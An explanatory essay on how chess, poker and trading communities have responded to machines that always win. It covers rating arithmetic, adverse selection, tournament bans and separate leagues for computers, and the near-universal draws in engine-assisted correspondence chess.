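# How human communities respond when an automated participant always wins

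## What it means for a machine to always win, and how a community can respond

Computer programs beat the best people at chess, Go and poker, and they have overtaken most people in high-speed trading, hacking competitions and a growing number of other contests. People in these fields have had to decide how to respond to a participant they cannot beat. Some kept the machines out, gave them a separate league, or looked for players who used them secretly. Others let everybody use them, changed the rules of the contest, or left. The most useful ideas for comparing these responses come from the statistics of rating systems, the economics of markets in which traders cannot judge each other, and a theory of how people behave when an organisation they rely on gets worse.

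An *engine* is a program that chooses moves in a board game such as chess. A *bot* is a program that takes part in a game, a market or an online forum in place of a person. A *declared machine* is an automated participant that everyone knows is automated. *Hidden use* is when a machine plays, or advises a player, while the opponent believes they face an unaided person.

### How big a gap "always" implies

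Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, designed the system that chess players use to compare their strength. The US Chess Federation adopted it in 1960, and FIDE, the International Chess Federation, followed in 1970. Each player has a number, the Elo rating, which goes up after better results than expected and down after worse ones. If player A has the rating Ra and player B has the rating Rb, then A's expected score per game is

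E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Two equally rated players each expect to score 0.5 per game. Every 400 points of rating difference multiplies the ratio between the two expected scores by ten, so a player who is 400 points ahead expects about 0.91 per game and the opponent about 0.09.

A person rated 2850 is 750 points behind an engine rated 3600. Since 750/400 is 1.875 and 10^1.875 is about 75, the person's expected score is 1/(1 + 75), or 0.013 per game. That is about 1.3 points from 100 games, which the person could get from two or three draws and no wins.

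Both numbers are realistic, though the engine's is somewhat low. Magnus Carlsen led FIDE's list of 1 May 2026 with a rating of 2840, according to Chess.com's *Sindarov Rises To No. 5, Erdogmus Becomes Youngest-Ever 2700* (2026). CCRL, a group of volunteers, rates engines by playing them against each other. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists the leading engines at 3829 and 4101 in two variants of chess that shuffle the starting position.

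Human and engine ratings are not directly comparable, because Elo ratings compare players only within the pool of opponents who produced them, and modern engines earn theirs against other engines. Swedish testers who kept an older engine list lowered it by 100 points in 2000 because its top ratings looked too high next to human results. The Elo formula predicts that a person rated 2840 would score one point in roughly 300 games against an engine rated 3829, but this is best read as a rough guess at the size of the gap. The formula is slightly off even between people. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* reports that in 836 games with a gap of exactly 400 points, the favourites scored 88.2%, compared with the 91% the formula predicts.

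The person would still be expected to score very little if the 750-point gap in the example were wrong by 200 points. The expected score from 100 games would be about 4 points if the true gap were 550, and about 0.4 if it were 950. In the official table in FIDE's rating regulations (2023), any gap above 735 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 1.0 and the weaker player .00.

In poker and financial markets, "always" has a looser meaning. Luck decides single hands and trades, so a machine with an edge often loses one but still comes out ahead over thousands of them.

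### Known machines and hidden ones

When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, everyone knew a machine was playing. Losing to a declared machine may hurt and may change what people think their skill is worth, but the loser knows what the result means and can decline the next game. Someone who loses to a hidden machine lacks the information to interpret the result or to decide whether to play it again.

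Under FIDE's rating rules, a player would lose more points to a secret engine than to a declared one. FIDE lists only people registered through a national federation, so its list contains no engines, but suppose it did rate a game between a person rated 2000 and a declared engine rated 3600. For players below 2650, the regulations treat any gap above 400 points as 400, which gives the person an expected score of .08. The rating change is the actual score minus the expected score, multiplied by 20 for most adults at that level, so the person would lose 1.6 points. If somebody secretly used the same engine under a name also rated 2000, the person's expected score would be .50, and they would lose 10 points to the same moves.

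The damage also extends to games in which no machine took part. A player who knows that some opponents cheat, but cannot tell which, has reason to doubt every loss, so honest opponents come under suspicion when they play well.

Some arenas fall in between. Everyone in a stock market knows that fast automated traders take part, but an investor who places an order seldom knows whether one of them is on the other side of the trade.

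### How doubt can empty a market

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard economic account of what such doubt does to traders, using second-hand cars as the example. The owner of a car has learned whether it is good or a "lemon", but a buyer cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them, and the average car on offer gets worse. Buyers then offer less, the owners of middling cars withdraw too, and the decline continues.

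Akerlof's model shows that trade can fall all the way to zero. In round dollar figures, suppose owners value their cars at anything from nothing to $2,000, spread evenly, and buyers value the same cars at 50% more than their owners do. If both sides could see the quality, every car could sell at a price that suited both. But if buyers can judge only the average quality, a price of $1,000 will attract only owners who value their cars at $1,000 or less. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, who will not pay $1,000 for it. At a price of $600, the average car is worth only $450 to a buyer. Whatever the price, the average car on offer is worth at most three quarters of it to a buyer, so nobody buys. Akerlof therefore counted both the losses of cheated buyers and the loss of honest business as costs of dishonesty.

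Insurers already called this mechanism *adverse selection*. As premiums rise, healthy people drop their policies, leaving the customers most likely to claim. More generally, the term means the loss people suffer when they keep dealing with better-informed or faster counterparties.

The argument carries over to a hypothetical poker room with 80 people and 20 bots, where nobody can tell them apart. A player who wins $5 an hour when playing people and loses $20 an hour when playing bots breaks even, because one opponent in five is a bot. Players who win less than $5 an hour from people lose money overall. If 20 of them leave, bots make up 20 of the remaining 80 players, or one in four. A player who wins $6 an hour from people was making money before but now loses it. If that player leaves too, the share of bots rises again.

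It is less clear how far this applies where no money is at stake. A casual chess player who meets a hidden engine loses some points and half an hour, and may not mind much. The model also assumes that buyers learn nothing about individual cars, and Akerlof listed institutions that people build to remedy that: guarantees, brand names, chains and licences. These have likely counterparts in games. A site that refunds what players lost to a cheat is offering a guarantee, a site with a reputation for clean games has a brand to protect, and an identity check works somewhat like a licence. People can also rely on those they know. Akerlof quotes a shopkeeper in a Hong Kong fishing village who gave credit to anyone who anchored regularly in the bay but was wary of giving it to strangers. A private poker game among friends depends on the same sort of knowledge.

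### Six responses

A community that faces an unbeatable machine has six broad options, and it can use several at once. Chess has examples of most of them.

- A *ban* is a rule that machines, or machine help, may not take part. FIDE's *Article 11*, a part of the Laws of Chess, forbids players to use notes or advice during a game, or to have any electronic device that the arbiter has not approved.
- *Separation* gives machines their own league, ranking, account type or trading venue. Lichess, a free chess site, lets labelled bot accounts play people by challenge but keeps them out of tournaments and leaderboards.
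- *Detection* is the search for hidden use, through play statistics, software checks or surveillance. A FIDE rule text from 2014, which ChessBase's *Cambio de la regla antitrampas de la FIDE* reproduced, let arbiters have players' clothes and bags inspected in private.
- *Permission* is a rule that lets every participant use the machine. PlayStrategy, a site for chess and other board games, tolerates computer help in a casual game if the opponent has explicitly agreed to it.
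- A *rule change* alters the contest or its scoring so that the stronger side's advantage does less harm. From December 2024, under FIDE's *CM4 2024 12 Table of changes* (2024), rapid and blitz games across a gap of 600 points or more no longer count for rating if one player is above 2600. That rule deals with mismatches between people, but the same device would work for a machine.
- *Exit* means that people leave the activity, or move to a version of it without machines. An online poker player who suspects bots may close the account and play in a casino instead.

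Separation works for declared machines, because their owners have no reason to hide them. PlayStrategy, for example, tells people who want computer assistance to open a bot account, and a hobby programmer will happily do so. But a community also needs a ban, and a way to catch those who break it, to deal with people who secretly use a computer to take rating points or money from others.

Trying to catch cheats can produce a *false positive*, in which the system wrongly flags an honest participant as using a machine. Requiring stronger grounds for suspicion protects more honest people but lets more cheats through. Some operators reserve wide discretion. World Chess, a commercial site, states that it may close any account without warning and without providing evidence of a breach. This makes enforcement quick but leaves a wrongly accused player with little to argue against.

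One site can also apply different responses to different games. Lichess' *Fair play* forbids engines, opening books and other people's advice in real-time games between people. In correspondence games, where players can take days over a move, it allows opening books but still forbids engines. A person playing against the site's own AI may use all three. The rules are stricter when the other player relies more on facing an unaided person.

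### Leaving and complaining

Unlike the other five responses, exit doesn't need anyone to organise it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that when a firm, a club or a state gets worse, the people who depend on it can leave, which is *exit*, or stay and press for improvement, which is *voice*. A chess player uses exit by closing an account, and uses voice by writing in the site's forum that bot accounts are lowering people's ratings and proposing that bots play rated games only against other bots.

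Exit and voice can work against each other. A credible threat to leave gives a complaint more weight, but people who can leave easily often do so without complaining. Hirschman's starting point was the Nigerian railways, which kept running badly even though trucks competed with them for freight. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to trucks, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain. Hirschman uses "loyalty" to mean whatever keeps people in place long enough to try voice first.

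When players leave, an operator can't easily tell why. Their numbers could be falling because of bots, a rival site or the start of summer. Players who complain say what the problem is, but they may not be typical. People who play for a living have more reason to argue about bots than someone who plays two evenings a month, and an operator can easily mistake their views for everyone's.

### Where the arenas differ

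Whether the machine is declared has the largest effect on which responses are possible, for the reasons above. But arenas with equally well-hidden machines can still have very different outcomes, and four other features help explain why.

In poker and trading, money passes from losers to winners, so a machine that wins steadily keeps taking money from everyone else, and its owner has a continuing incentive to hide it and bring in more machines. In an unpaid chess game, the winner gains rating points and perhaps some pride. Akerlof's spiral should be strongest where people lose money.

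People also take part for different reasons. Those who play for rank need results to reflect skill, and hidden use of a machine undermines that. Those who play for enjoyment may not mind a machine if the game is good, but may mind very much if they came for the company. People who play or trade for income will tolerate a great deal but leave when they no longer earn enough.

A community's response can also depend on who sets the rules and who profits from activity. FIDE, the governing body of chess, is a federation of national federations. A commercial poker or trading site may earn a fee on every hand or trade, and bots pay the same fee as people. In the short run, the site can make money from bots that are driving its human customers away, and it usually knows far more than those customers about how many bots there are. It still has a reason to care, since a site full of bots with nobody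 to beat is worth nothing, but its interests can diverge from the players' for quite a while before that point.

Lastly, communities differ in whether their members have somewhere else to go. An online chess player can switch sites in a minute, but a grandmaster who dislikes FIDE's rules has no other world federation of equal standing to join, and someone who wants to own shares has to buy them in a market where fast traders operate. Where the alternatives are poor, steady participation is weak evidence that people are content.

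## Chess tournaments: machines admitted, then given their own events

Chess programs began entering ordinary tournaments in 1967, when an average club player could beat them. US organisers accepted them for about twenty years, then increasingly turned them away as they became stronger than most of the human entrants. Programs seem to have last played in a rated US event in 1995, two years before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

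### Mac Hack and the terms of entry

On 21 January 1967, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took a 60-pound teletype by taxi to a weekend tournament in Boston. According to CASTAC's *MacHack VI*, they connected it by telephone to a room-sized computer a few miles away, which ran Mac Hack, a chess program written mainly by Richard Greenblatt. An operator beside the board typed in the opponent's moves and received the program's replies. Mac Hack lost four games and drew one.

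The Massachusetts chess federation required the program to join before it could compete, and the national federation, now called US Chess, gave it an honorary membership. Chess for All Ages' *That 'History-Making Tournament'* (2017) reprints a report by the tournament director, Benjamin Landey, who described the entry as "part of serious scientific research". Landey gave the program's provisional rating as 1239, called it a beginner, and hoped it would play regularly so that people could measure its strength more accurately. In 1967, a program could get a rating only by playing rated opponents, all of whom were people.

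Mac Hack won 3 games, lost 12 and drew 3 in four tournaments that year, according to *MacHack Attack*. ChessBase reports that the program won the prize for its rating class at a local event, so the later rule against machines taking prizes did not yet apply there.

By the end of the 1970s, many of the top programs played at a rating level of about 2000, according to the Computer History Museum's *Middle Game*. In 1988 Hitech, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, won the Pennsylvania state championship. The Pittsburgh Chess Club's *Early computer chess in Pittsburgh* describes it as the first program to earn a senior master's rating (2400 or more).

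Players and tournament directors later recalled the terms of entry in *No Computers Allowed (TLA)*, a thread that Jones started on the US Chess forum. The developer had to register the program as a computer member and enter it, so someone who had just bought a chess computer could not enter it. Entry required a fee, but the program could not win a prize. Players who did not want to face the program could sign a sheet before the tournament, and the director would pair them with someone else.

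FIDE, the international federation, similarly restricted prize money. Since 1993, its *Playing Rules for Computers* have made machines in human tournaments eligible only for special computer prizes, if there are any. Under the same rules, the operator who moves the pieces for the machine must follow its instructions and may offer a draw only if the program indicates one, but may resign on its behalf.

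### Why people refused, and why developers kept coming

Winter's *Chess and Computers* reprints a 1989 letter from Ludwig Steinkohl, a reader in West Germany. He reported that some players in German, Austrian and Swiss tournaments refused to play computers because they wanted to raise their Elo ratings and games against computers did not count towards them. He asked whether computers should therefore have ratings too.

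Rating the machines would have removed that objection, but players would still have had reasons to refuse. In the US the programs had ratings and the games counted, yet many players still signed the sheet. One likely reason is that a rating calculation accounts for an opponent's strength, while a tournament score does not. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2000 who avoided a program rated 2400 and played an equal opponent instead gained about 0.4 points on average. That is nearly the half point awarded for a draw, which can decide a prize. Facing a human rated 2400 would have lowered the player's expected score just as much, but players could not opt out of human opponents.

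Other people did not want to play a machine. In September 1990, Schaeffer told an online newsgroup in *A taste of things to come?* (1990) that Chinook, a checkers program Schaeffer had written with five colleagues, had come second in the US National Open. That result earned Chinook the right to challenge the world champion, Marion Tinsley, if the American Checker Federation would allow it. Chess players replied with worries about their own game. Michael Kaufman asked why computers were in chess tournaments at all, since nobody would expect to face one in a spelling bee. Melvin Nicholson wrote that if computers joined the masters' circle they would "eventually kill the game", because no human could compete with them.

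Will Bralick thought of chess as a human activity and had no interest in a game without a human opponent, however well the computer played. Hans van Staveren cited Bobby Fischer's remark about enjoying crushing the other player's ego, and asked what fun there was in beating something that could not suffer. A weaker program might have reassured Nicholson, but it would not have answered Bralick's or van Staveren's objection.

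Paolo Ciancarini, then at Yale, explained the developers' position in the same discussion. Companies wanted ratings to use in their advertising and often sponsored the tournaments they entered, while academics considered games against people the best test of their programs. Another contributor had twice played in events where the person entering the program offered cash to the lowest-rated player who beat it.

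Buyers of chess computers also had an interest in the machines' ratings. Later in the US Chess thread *No Computers Allowed (TLA)*, one member pointed out that a higher price does not guarantee a stronger computer. The two cheapest models in the federation's shop were rated above 1600 and a more expensive one above 2200, so the member concluded that the more expensive one was worth the money. Ratings earned only against other machines are less useful to buyers because they may not match the human scale.

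### Championships for computers only

Developers already had computer-only chess tournaments to enter. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computer scientists, held the first in 1970 at its annual conference in New York. Newborn, one of the organisers, describes it in *Pitting Computers Against Each Other . . . in Chess* (2020). Tony Marsland of Bell Telephone Laboratories had proposed showing a single chess program at the conference, and he and Newborn decided that a tournament would be more exciting. Six programs played three rounds, most of them running on computers elsewhere, with moves sent by terminal or telephone. CHESS 3.0, written by three students at Northwestern University, won all its games.

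When the ACM held its first computer chess championship in 1970, the programs were so weak that the audience laughed at their blunders, and nobody intended the event to protect human players. The ACM held the championship every year for a quarter of a century, and a close community of programmers grew up around it. When human tournaments began to exclude programs, the developers could still get test games at the championship.

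According to Winter's collection, the grandmaster David Bronstein guessed on Moscow television in 1963 that people and machines would have separate championships by 2000.

Developers who still wanted strong human opponents for their programs could arrange games openly. In 1988 Hans Berliner, who led the Hitech project, organised a tournament in Pittsburgh to give leading programs experience against strong human players. The international master Alex Ivanov won. Deep Thought, a program by the graduate student Feng-hsiung Hsu and colleagues, shared second place with two human players.

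### How the opt-out broke down

Most open chess tournaments use the Swiss system, which pairs players in each round with others who have the same or nearly the same score. If one or two players refuse to face a program, the director can easily pair it with someone else. But if the program is near the top and many of the other leaders refuse to play it, the director has to look further down the standings for an opponent.

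One director on the US Chess forum had admitted programs to tournaments in the early 1990s but stopped because so many players asked not to face them. The director posted links to the old results, and another member used them to work out at least how many people had refused. In one event, a program with 2.5 points from three games played someone who had only 1, which could happen only if at least five of the 15 people had opted out. The pairing gave that person a very hard game and tested the program against a weaker opponent than its score warranted. In another event, at least two of nine people had opted out.

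More players opted out of facing programs as the programs got stronger, until organisers began to exclude machines altogether by putting "no computers", or "NC", in their tournament announcements. Bralick had suggested in 1990 that sponsors would make every tournament "NC" once programs were good enough and players generally refused to face them. A director who had beaten Hitech at the World Open recalled that players disliked being ground down for four to six hours by a "remorseless machine", even one that could not take their prize.

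US Chess later removed the individual right to refuse. According to forum members, the change came between the 1993 and 2003 editions of its rulebook. An organiser who wanted to admit computers had to say so in advance, and anyone who then entered had to play them if paired. This solved the pairing problem because every entrant had accepted the machine, but organisers who admitted one risked losing entries, and few had any reason to do so. "NC" (no computers) became the default, and the federation's office eventually started cutting it from announcements as unnecessary.

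Forum members first guessed that programs last played in about 1991 or 1992. One member then searched the membership records and found two later cases. A master-strength program listed as "B P" played its last rated game in March 1995, and another named Spector played in a tournament that June. Most other programs had stopped playing by then. US Chess' *Official Rules of Chess* (2025) records that the federation deleted its rules for computer participants in 2024. By the time Jones asked about the old label, a newcomer had taken it to mean that parents could not bring their laptops.

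### Deep Blue, and a Dutch experiment

IBM hired Hsu and two colleagues from the Deep Thought team in 1989 to build the machine that became Deep Blue. That year Kasparov told a French magazine, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" Deep Blue beat him 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match in May 1997. The two sides played that match by special agreement, and it did not change the rules of ordinary tournaments. US players had by then spent a decade deciding what to do about strong programs, because a program that couldn't beat the world champion could still ruin a weekend tournament for a player rated 2000.

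In 2000, by contrast, the Dutch federation let the program Fritz into its national championship. *Dutch Championship with Fritz* (Friedel, 2000) sets out the terms. Fritz could become Dutch champion but could not win money. If it tied for first place, the title would go to a person, and it could not take part in a tiebreak because faster games would favour it. Anyone who refused to play Fritz would lose that game by default, whereas players in the US could avoid a machine without penalty.

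Paul van der Sterren, a former champion, still refused to play Fritz, and Manuel Bosboom resigned against it after four moves. Max Euwe Centrum's *Fritz zorgt voor opwinding bij Nederlands kampioenschap* (2020) reports that Van der Sterren finished third and said he would have refused even if the title had depended on it. Fritz scored 7 points out of 11, including those two free wins, and shared third to fifth place. It scored 5 in the nine contested games, so it was clearly beatable. Players who knew computers kept the position closed, and Fritz shuffled its pieces about.

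The tournament was a success for the organisers in some ways. It reached the front page of *De Telegraaf*, a national newspaper, and drew more television crews than ever. The first prize rose from 16,000 to 40,000 guilders, though Friedel attributed the record prize fund partly to the abolition of appearance fees. But the Max Euwe Centrum found no real supporters of Fritz's participation among the players. The Israeli league also experimented that year, allowing each team one computer, according to a note on the Chessprogramming wiki.

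### Bot accounts online

Online, Lichess has kept machines and people on the same site by letting each person decide, game by game, whether to play a machine. It barred labelled bot accounts from tournaments and leaderboards, and also from the lobby and matchmaking pools, where people look for any available opponent. A person therefore plays a declared bot, in a casual or rated game, only by sending it a challenge or accepting one.

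This opt-in avoids the trouble that the US opt-out caused. A challenge involves only two players, so declining one does not disrupt anyone else's pairings.

Lichess had much the same reason for allowing rated games against bots as the developers of the 1980s. It had once tried to rate the levels of its built-in computer opponent, but the ratings were useless because people did not play seriously with nothing at stake. As a compromise, people gain or lose half the usual number of points against a bot. Lichess also expected few bots, since creating one takes technical knowledge, and thought they would not visibly change the spread of ratings as long as they made up less than 0.1% of new accounts.

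Lichess did not plan any contests for the bots, reasoning that whoever had the most powerful computer would win. None of these rules covers secret engine use on ordinary accounts.

### Did people stop playing?

Nicholson's fear that computers would kill the game can now be checked against more than thirty years of membership figures. The longest series covering the years before and after Deep Blue comes from US Chess, which people join mainly to play in rated tournaments.

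| Date | US Chess members | Around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 59,779 | Two years after Bobby Fischer won the world title |
| 1990 | 52,898 | Programs at master level |
| 1995 | 81,808 | Last program in a rated US event |
| 2000 | 85,396 | Three years after Deep Blue's win |
| 2002 | 88,908 | Peak of the first long rise |
| 2010 | 76,812 | Engines far stronger than any person |
| February 2020 | 94,948 | Just before the pandemic |
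| April 2021 | 51,777 | Lowest point of the pandemic |
| February 2024 | 117,716 | Record high |
| June 2025 | 111,898 | End of the financial year |

The figures for 1974, 1990 and 2002 are from Chess for All Ages (2014). Those for 1995, 2000 and 2010 are less certain, because a reader copied them from Wikipedia into *USCF members by year*, a forum thread by ngorongoro. The rest are from US Chess's *Promotional Memberships Report* (2025).

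Chess federation membership was higher three years after Deep Blue's win than two years before it. It then fell by 14% between 2002 and 2010, as engines were becoming much stronger than human players. The engines may have discouraged some players, but the fall also coincided with the spread of online play, which doesn't require federation membership.

When organisers cancelled tournaments in 2020 because of the pandemic, membership fell by 45% in 14 months. No drop close to that size followed the 1997 match.

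The reasons for the growth are less clear. Macauley Peterson, a reader of Chess for All Ages, attributed most of the rise in the 1990s to a boom in school chess. If he was right, some adults could have left while total membership still rose, because more children joined. Membership had also jumped earlier, from 11,202 in 1968 to 59,779 in 1974, while the mainstream press followed Fischer's pursuit of the title.

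The recent rise has several overlapping causes. Big Think points to the thousands of Americans who took up online chess when the pandemic kept them at home, and to *The Queen's Gambit*, a Netflix drama about a chess prodigy released in October 2020. Live streaming by popular players probably helped too. US Chess membership kept falling for six months after the series came out, presumably because there were few tournaments to enter. It later rose from 55,266 in May 2022 to 106,073 a year later, according to US Chess' *Promotional Memberships Report* (2023). The federation's annual report for 2023 says that April, May and June of that year also each set a record for games played in person.

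Cheap memberships for young people also raised the total. US Chess sells blocks of discounted vouchers to schools and clubs. It issued 4,432 in the year to mid-2023 and 19,643 in the following year, when total membership grew by only about 7,400. Not every voucher leads to a new member, but without the vouchers the February 2024 record might well have been lower.

The online numbers are much larger and harder to interpret. *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026) reports that the site passed 250 million members in early 2026, and that growth in early 2023 was fast enough to strain its servers. The total counts registered accounts, so it presumably includes people who tried the site once and people who signed up twice. Chess.com did not exist before Deep Blue, so it has no figure from that time for comparison.

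Chess has survived machines that nobody can beat. It is less certain that it survived because organisers kept the machines out of tournaments, since no large federation kept admitting them for comparison. A game can also decline for reasons other than unbeatable machines. In 1990, when Tinsley was still ahead of Chinook, Schaeffer already thought that checkers might be dying, because it had attracted few young players in twenty years.

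The public has stayed interested in human chess champions even though they are no longer the best players. Magnus Carlsen won the $250,000 first prize when chess debuted at the Esports World Cup in 2025, although any leading engine would have been a heavy favourite against every player there.

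## Correspondence chess: what happened where engines were allowed

Correspondence chess players have days or weeks to think about each move, which they used to send by postcard and now mostly enter on a website. Ordinary tournaments forbid engines, but the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets every player consult one. At the top level, almost all games are now drawn.

### Why a ban was hard to enforce

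Under the ICCF (2026) rules, a player in a standard online event has 50 days for every ten moves and usually plays everyone else in the section at the same time. A game can last more than a year. Correspondence players are unsupervised at home, in front of the computer they use to send their moves, whereas an arbiter at an ordinary tournament can take away a player's phone.

Statistics on a player's moves are also less useful for detecting engine use than in faster chess. A run of near-perfect moves looks suspicious if the player had ten seconds for each, but an honest correspondence player who studies a position for two weeks should find many of the moves an engine would suggest.

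The Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) still bans engines, except in separate "Advanced" games. Under its rules, a player who can prove that an opponent broke the ban has seven days after the game to report it. A player whose only evidence is the opponent's moves will rarely have proof.

Several organisers, including ICCF, allowed engines because they could not reliably keep them out. Many strong players were comfortable with that. A 2006 report on correspondence chess, published by FIDE, described a strong belief among them that programs would "never kill" their game, and defended modern tools as ethical. It cited a correspondence grandmaster's win against Hydra, a powerful chess machine. Players could still improve on an engine's suggestions at that time, so they had plenty left to compete over.

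ICCF players must decide on their own moves, but they may first consult any publicly available source, including engines and tablebases. Tablebases give the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces. Under the ICCF (2020) laws, a player who reaches such a position can claim the win or draw. Players in individual events may not ask another person for advice.

### A world championship without a real win

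Hans Berliner, who later led the Hitech project, won the fifth world championship in 1968. Silver (2022), in *Jon Edwards wins the 32nd World Correspondence Championship*, gives his score as 14 points out of 16, three more than the runner-up.

Jon Edwards, an American, won the 32nd championship in 2022 with a score of +2. Edwards (2023) acknowledges in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that one of his two wins came from a clerical error. Four of the 17 finalists had nine points each, and Edwards won the title on a tie-break, according to MercerMe's *Hopewell resident is correspondence chess champ*.

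The next final ran from November 2022 to August 2025, and no one won a game through play. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws in 136 games. The other ten counted as wins because Aleksandr Dronov, a former world champion, died before finishing them. His ten opponents in those games shared the title. The totals imply that the other six players had already drawn with him. They finished half a point behind without losing a game.

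ICCF's usual tie-breaks could not have separated the ten champions, because all ten had beaten only Dronov and drawn their other 15 games. Those tie-breaks are, in order, the number of wins, a score that weights each result by the opponent's final score, and the results of games between the tied players. ICCF has since changed its rule for when a player dies, and in individual events adjudicators now usually decide the unfinished games from the positions on the board. Under that rule, the 33rd final might well have ended with all 136 games drawn.

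The 34th final began in December 2024. By August 2026, players had finished 54% of the games, and all of those were draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The remaining games may be more likely to produce a win, since players often agree quickly to a draw in a level position but play on when one side has a chance to win.

About 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments are draws, according to *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025). At that rate, a 136-game final would have about three decisive games, too few to rank its 17 players.

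Players usually win chess games because their opponents make mistakes, and engines now prevent most of the serious ones. Edwards recently checked some of his old correspondence games with modern engines and found serious errors in almost all of them. Most players can now afford a computer powerful enough to avoid such errors, so an engine gives nobody much of an advantage.

When nearly everyone draws, a single win can decide a tournament, which makes other forms of cheating more valuable. For example, someone who controls two accounts could have one lose to the other on purpose. *Report of the Rules Director* (Doren, 2025) describes a months-long investigation that led ICCF to close six accounts whose users were not the people named on them. ICCF now explicitly bans multiple accounts. It doesn't have to look for engine use, because it allows engines, but it still has to check who is playing.

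### What the players compete at

Edwards' games show what a person could add to an engine and how that contribution has shrunk. In one earlier game, the engines of the time preferred a line that left White a pawn ahead. Edwards realised that Black could then block the position and draw, so he chose a move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the engines to calculate. In 2017, Edwards beat the Russian correspondence champion, Evgeny Lobanov, with a new twelfth move he had prepared before the game. The move appeared to lose a piece in a shallow computer search, but a deeper search confirmed that it worked.

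Engines that use neural networks to evaluate positions have since removed most of these opportunities. Edwards thinks the main remaining hope is to manoeuvre for a very long time in positions where the pawns are fixed. In the 32nd final, he chose an opening that his opponent, Sergey Osipov, had previously handled inaccurately. He then spent nearly 40 moves forcing Osipov to advance one pawn one square. His next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which would have let Osipov claim a draw. Edwards tried something else, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

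Players also compete through their tools and preparation. They search databases of millions of games, study each opponent's past openings and look up positions with similar pawn structures. According to the podcast Back in America, Edwards trains neural networks on top correspondence games using a server at home. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, Edwards (2023) said that people had inspired and directed the new ideas and long manoeuvres, with computers checking them. He had very powerful machines, but answered "no" when he considered whether the best computers had simply won.

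This account of the work may well be accurate, but recent results make it hard to tell how much the work still matters. Nearly all the finalists got the same score, even if some had much better ideas than others. A player who accepted the engine's first choice on every move might have done about as well.

Some players no longer enjoy correspondence chess. The blogger Tartajubow gave it up after decades because "watching my engine play my opponent's engine was no fun" (*Random Posts*, 2025).

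### How many people still play

ICCF's recent figures do not show a general collapse. Players can enter its world championship in the preliminaries or, if they qualify, at a later stage. ICCF also runs *norm tournaments*, in which a good enough score counts towards a title such as grandmaster.

| Players entering | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World championship preliminaries | | | 180 | 221 |
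| World championship semi-finals | | | 135 | 130 |
| Norm tournaments, full year | 1,023 | 1,086 | 1,000 | |
| Norm tournaments, January to June | | | 504 | 406 |

According to Tani's two reports, entries to the preliminaries rose by 23% in 2026, while norm tournaments had 19% fewer players in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. ICCF had just added new ways to qualify for the preliminaries, which may account for some of the rise.

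The championship's 34th final started with 15 players because Tani could not find 17 who were both qualified and willing to play. He has scheduled the next final for 2027, hoping to fill all 17 places. Frequent draws may be part of the reason for the shortage. ICCF normally requires more wins than losses for promotion to a higher stage, so if everyone in a section draws every game, nobody is promoted.

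Titles have become more common. ICCF awarded 347 in the year to March 2024 and 462 in the following year (Frerichs, 2025, *Report of the Qualifications Commissioner to the ICCF Congress*), then 841 in the next 14 months (Frerichs, 2026, *Report of the Qualifications Commissioner to the ICCF Congress 2026*). This increase doesn't imply that players are winning more games, because a norm requires only the score expected of someone with the minimum rating for the title. Against opponents who average about that rating, a player can reach that score by drawing every game.

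These figures cannot show whether allowing engines drove people away, because they start long after engines became common. KSZGK's *The ICCF Rating system* gives an older figure of 2,353 players with at least 30 rated games on an early ICCF list. Lockwood's *ICCF Services Director's Report to Congress* (2025) puts the market for the federation's kind of chess at "no more than a few thousand worldwide". The older figure counts people with long playing records and the 2025 figure is a rough estimate of everyone interested, so they do not give a trend. They suggest that this kind of chess was a small pursuit before strong engines and remains one.

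ICCF has other problems that could drive players away. Lockwood describes a shortage of money and a website nearly fifteen years old, while Chess.com and Lichess have far larger software budgets. Postal play has almost disappeared. In *Report of the Postal Tournament Office*, Tani (2025) counts 33 players in the postal tournaments that started in 2024, down from 44 the year before.

### Attempts to make results matter again

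One response is a new tie-break, the *prediction criterion*, which organisers of individual tournaments can use. During an agreed stretch of the game, each player must send at least one conditional move with every actual move, guessing the opponent's reply and committing to an answer. Each correct guess earns a point. If the game is drawn, the player with more points wins the tie-break, and Black wins it if the points are level. BdF's *Nachrichten vom Weltfernschachverband* (2025) lists the Janko Bohak Memorial as one event using it.

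The prediction criterion will separate many tied players, but it rewards a different skill from finding good moves. A player who correctly guesses which engine the opponent uses could do well at it.

Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist, has proposed scoring some draws as better than others. A win is worth 5–0. A draw is worth 3–1 to the player with more material on the board at the end, or 2–2 if neither side has an advantage. ICCF's laws forbid uneven scores such as ¾–¼ for a game. A test tournament with 13 strong players and 78 games began in November 2025, but it uses Rutar's points only to break ties.

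Readers of Nickel's article raised several objections. One pointed out that the side with less material is sometimes winning, and expected players to stop sacrificing pieces for an attack, which would lead to even more draws. Another thought that a player a pawn down in a drawn endgame would drag it out, hoping to win the pawn back. Rutar replied that White, who moves first, would have a reason to avoid lifeless openings, because a 2–2 draw would be a success for Black.

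The proposal would give players something to gain in positions that neither side can win. But players could also use their engines to aim for an equal 2–2 draw, and such draws might become as common as ordinary draws are now.

A more direct way to get wins is to start from an opening that already favours one side, as organisers of engine tournaments do and ICCF has also tried. In *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025), a forum thread, one participant welcomed a tournament in which he expected 99% of games to be decisive. But for a fair result, each pair of opponents needs to play the opening from both sides, and if both win with the favoured side, they are level again.

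ICCF has also created a world championship in Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. This makes most stored opening analysis useless, so players have to work out more for themselves. But they can still use engines, which play Chess960 extremely well.

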